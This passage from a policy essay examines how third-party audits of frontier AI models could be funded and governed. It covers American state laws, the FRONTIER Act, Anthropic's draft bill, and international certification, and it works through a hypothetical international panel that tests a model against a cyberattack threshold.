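- a fund that a regulator runs
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- a levy on the whole industry
- some combination of these

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want an honest audit, but only for losses they have insured. Those are unlikely to include a pandemic on another continent. Business customers likewise care most about failures that would hurt them. A levy or a regulator's fund would protect the wider public better, and of these options it most closely resembles the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues did not choose between the options because there is little evidence on most of them, but wanted progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

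They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. A government would approve its standards. The body could pay more than government salaries to compete for staff. To stop one country from controlling it, several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members. A significant share of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

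Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more business if audits became compulsory. That is a good reason to keep auditors from controlling the body that oversees them, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

### American laws and bills

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for publishing the results. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling audits. Its companion, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 ordered a study of how the state could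 license auditors.

The most detailed proposal is a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which would apply to any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million. The developer could not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and neither could own a stake in the other.

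Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" that the Commerce Department had licensed. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, a question that no outsider decides under the companies' own policies. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

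1. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see the report.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
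5. The secretary may suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, explains the limits on the secretary. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

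Outside an emergency, the verifier has much less power. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, although regulations could make some of them compulsory. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would continue to judge its own use of AI.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Punto Informatico reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that the developer could pay them, though again the payment could not depend on the result. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a judge to block the model, but only if the foreseeable harm exceeded $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Punto Informatico objects that no known incident with AI agents has come close to those thresholds, so the law would hardly ever apply.

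| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the auditor? | The law requires independence | State register; standards to follow | Commerce Department, by licence | Commerce Department, by registration |
| Who chooses and pays? | Developer commissions the audit | Whoever commissions the audit | Developer, under conflict rules still to be written | Developer may pay, regardless of the result |
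| What follows a bad finding? | Publication | Depends on the law that requires the audit | Recommendations; in an emergency, an order from the secretary | In an emergency, a judge may block the model |

Anthropic's draft separates roles better at the last step than the FRONTIER Act does, because a judge decides before the government acts. The FRONTIER Act allows faster action but holds the hearing afterwards. Under both, the Commerce Department would supervise auditors while also promoting business, which repeats the arrangement Congress ended when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

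The other weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives the verifier a reason to be strict, but developers might never hire a strict one, and a developer that expected trouble would look for a lenient one.

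The bill has not advanced far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements, threatening laws like Illinois's. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary under which stronger state laws would survive. Ten days later the full text was still unavailable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

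Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the new margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat joining the House leadership, is writing his own testing and auditing bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shows that at least one developer supports compulsory audits. But Trump would have to sign any bill, unless Congress overrode his veto.

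### Capture and moats

The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but a paper it published in September warns of regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a rule that protects large companies because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act avoids the simplest kind of moat by exempting small developers from its audits. Large developers might still capture the system less visibly, by supplying the experts and tests that verifiers use to build their methods.

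The center also points out that the industry's proposals deal mostly with catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, adds that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. Her point applies most strongly to the Illinois law, where a bad audit leads mainly to a published report.

### Certifying countries

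Even if a country fully separated these roles, its government would still be judging its own companies on behalf of foreigners. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a remedy in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), based on the international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. A new international organization would set standards for how governments supervise civilian AI. It would then certify countries, rather than companies or models, against those standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

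Certification would stop a government from vouching for its own supervision, and it would not require foreigners to see anyone's models. But the government would still decide whether to approve each model, so a certified country could approve a dangerous one the week after the certifiers left. The import ban would also work only if customers could manage without the products of whichever country failed certification.

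Other proposals would give an international agency its own inspectors. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Trager and colleagues examined whether this could work. They assumed that governments would cheat and spy on each other and that nobody could fully trust existing chips. Even so, they thought a few determined parties could build some verification methods within one or two years, though other methods would need much larger investments.

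Inspectors of this kind could establish whether a country was hiding a large training run, but they would not settle whether a known model was too dangerous, because that requires someone to interpret test results.

### One model before an international panel

Suppose forty countries sign a treaty, and three of them, A, B and C, have frontier developers. An assembly in which every member has one vote adopts a threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model crosses it if, without human help, it completes at least 12 of 40 secret exercises in breaking into simulated power companies. The assembly can change the threshold, but only for models whose training has not yet started. A company in A now wants to release a new model.

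The assembly has already elected a pool of 30 panellists from lists that national science academies drew up. Panellists serve a single six-year term, so they don't need to please governments to win re-election. No country may have more than two. Panellists must sell any shares in AI companies, disclose their employers and clients from the past five years, and wait three years after their term before working for a developer. The treaty's staff draw seven names by lot for each case.

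A compulsory levy on developers pays for the system. If the developers together spend $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent raises $100 million, enough to test 20 models at $5 million each. The assembly fixes the rate for four years at a time, so nobody can cut it after an unwelcome ruling. Panellists receive the same salary regardless of how many models they clear.

The treaty's laboratory runs the exercises on the company's premises. Two of its teams work separately, and the company's engineers show both teams how to get the best performance out of the model. The company may submit evidence but can't choose the exercises or see them in advance. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the panel, like a financial auditor, may assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable.

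Panellists from Country A may not sit, and neither may those from B and C, because their countries' companies compete with A's. This leaves at least 24 people to draw from. Country A may send an assessor who joins the discussion but has no vote, and the members without frontier developers may together send another. If anyone challenges a panellist, three others from outside the case decide the challenge.

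The panel clears a model only if five of its seven members find it below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model. Country A might insist on its own voting member, like a judge ad hoc at the International Court of Justice. The countries without developers would then get one too, and clearance would need six votes out of nine. If those two members voted for their own sides, clearance would still need five votes from the other seven.

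Country A, the company or any other member may appeal within 14 days to nine different panellists, who consider the whole case afresh. Their decision is final. The model stays off the market during the appeal.

In this case, the model completes 14 exercises. The company shows that three of them had leaked into its training data, which reduces the score to 11. A company judging its own model could stop there and release it. Instead, the laboratory writes three new exercises, the model completes two, and the score rises to 13. The panel votes six to one that the model has crossed the threshold. Country A must now prevent its release until a second panel, drawn in the same way, accepts the company's safeguards.

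The table checks the design against the rule.

| Part of the design | How it meets the rule | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | The assembly adopts it before anyone knows which models it will catch | A, B and C may have bargained for a high one |
| Appointment | No party picks its judge or can offer another term | Governments still elect the pool |
| Funding | No developer can withhold a fee | The budget shrinks if the industry does, so the staff have some stake in its growth |
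| Testing | The company does not test itself | Its engineers could hold back what they know |
| Recusal | Neither A nor its main competitors vote | Other countries may depend on A's products or want to slow it down |
| Voting | One biased member seldom decides the result | Several members may share an outlook |
| Appeal | Different people decide, and countries at risk can appeal too | They come from the same pool and may defer to colleagues |

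Military models would be the largest gap, because few governments would show them to foreigners. The treaty could exempt models that only a country's armed forces use, and let the panel decide whether a model meets that description. The panel could often decide this from sales records, without examining the model. Even then, A would remain the only judge of its most secret systems.

### What it would cost

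Testing might take six weeks, the company's reply two weeks and the panel's decision another two. An appeal could add a month. If the model would earn $50 million a week, a ten-week wait would postpone $500 million in revenue. Testing the model while the company runs its own tests would shorten the delay, and a quick screening test could make the full procedure unnecessary for most models.

A leak could show a rival how the company built its model, or give the company the secret exercises, much as KPMG got hold of the inspection lists. Splitting the material among testers and making them work on monitored computers would reduce the danger. There is also software that lets outsiders test a model without seeing its inner workings. The non-profit OpenMined has tried its version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small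 systems that were not in commercial use.

Experts may be the hardest resource to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI, and the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States and Britain. Excluding nationals of countries with frontier developers could rule out most of the people who know how to run the tests. The design therefore excludes these nationals only from voting, and they can still work in the laboratory or give evidence.

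The leading states might refuse to join. American officials have rejected centralized international control of AI, and Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad. Similarly, China refused for more than a decade to let the PCAOB inspect Chinese audit firms whose clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those clients from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Countries without frontier developers could threaten to close their markets to uninspected models, but they would have to act together and be prepared to do without the models.

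### Partial steps

Most governments will not accept the whole design soon, but they could adopt parts of it. The list ranks five national measures, starting with the one that removes the most self-judging.

1. A regulator outside any department that promotes AI sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and must approve the safeguards before release. This takes the main decisions away from the developer, though the state still judges its own companies.
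2. A public body assigns auditors and pays them from a levy, and they decide whether a model has crossed the developer's own threshold. The developer still sets the threshold and chooses the safeguards.
3. The developer picks and pays a licensed verifier, which reports to the government directly. The FRONTIER Act works this way, with emergency powers in reserve.
4. The developer may change its threshold only for models it has not yet trained. This costs almost nothing and stops one specific abuse.
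5. An outside auditor checks whether the developer followed its own policy, as in the White House Accord. The developer keeps every decision, but it becomes harder to misreport what it did.

Certification could be added to any of these, and would be worth more the higher a country stood on the list.

Moving from the third step to the second would require few new experts, since the same people could run the same tests. In the FRONTIER Act, it would mean replacing the clause that requires a developer to retain a verifier with one that lets a public body assign the verifier, and adding a levy to pay for it. The results from Gujarat suggest the change might matter a good deal, although factory smoke is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model.
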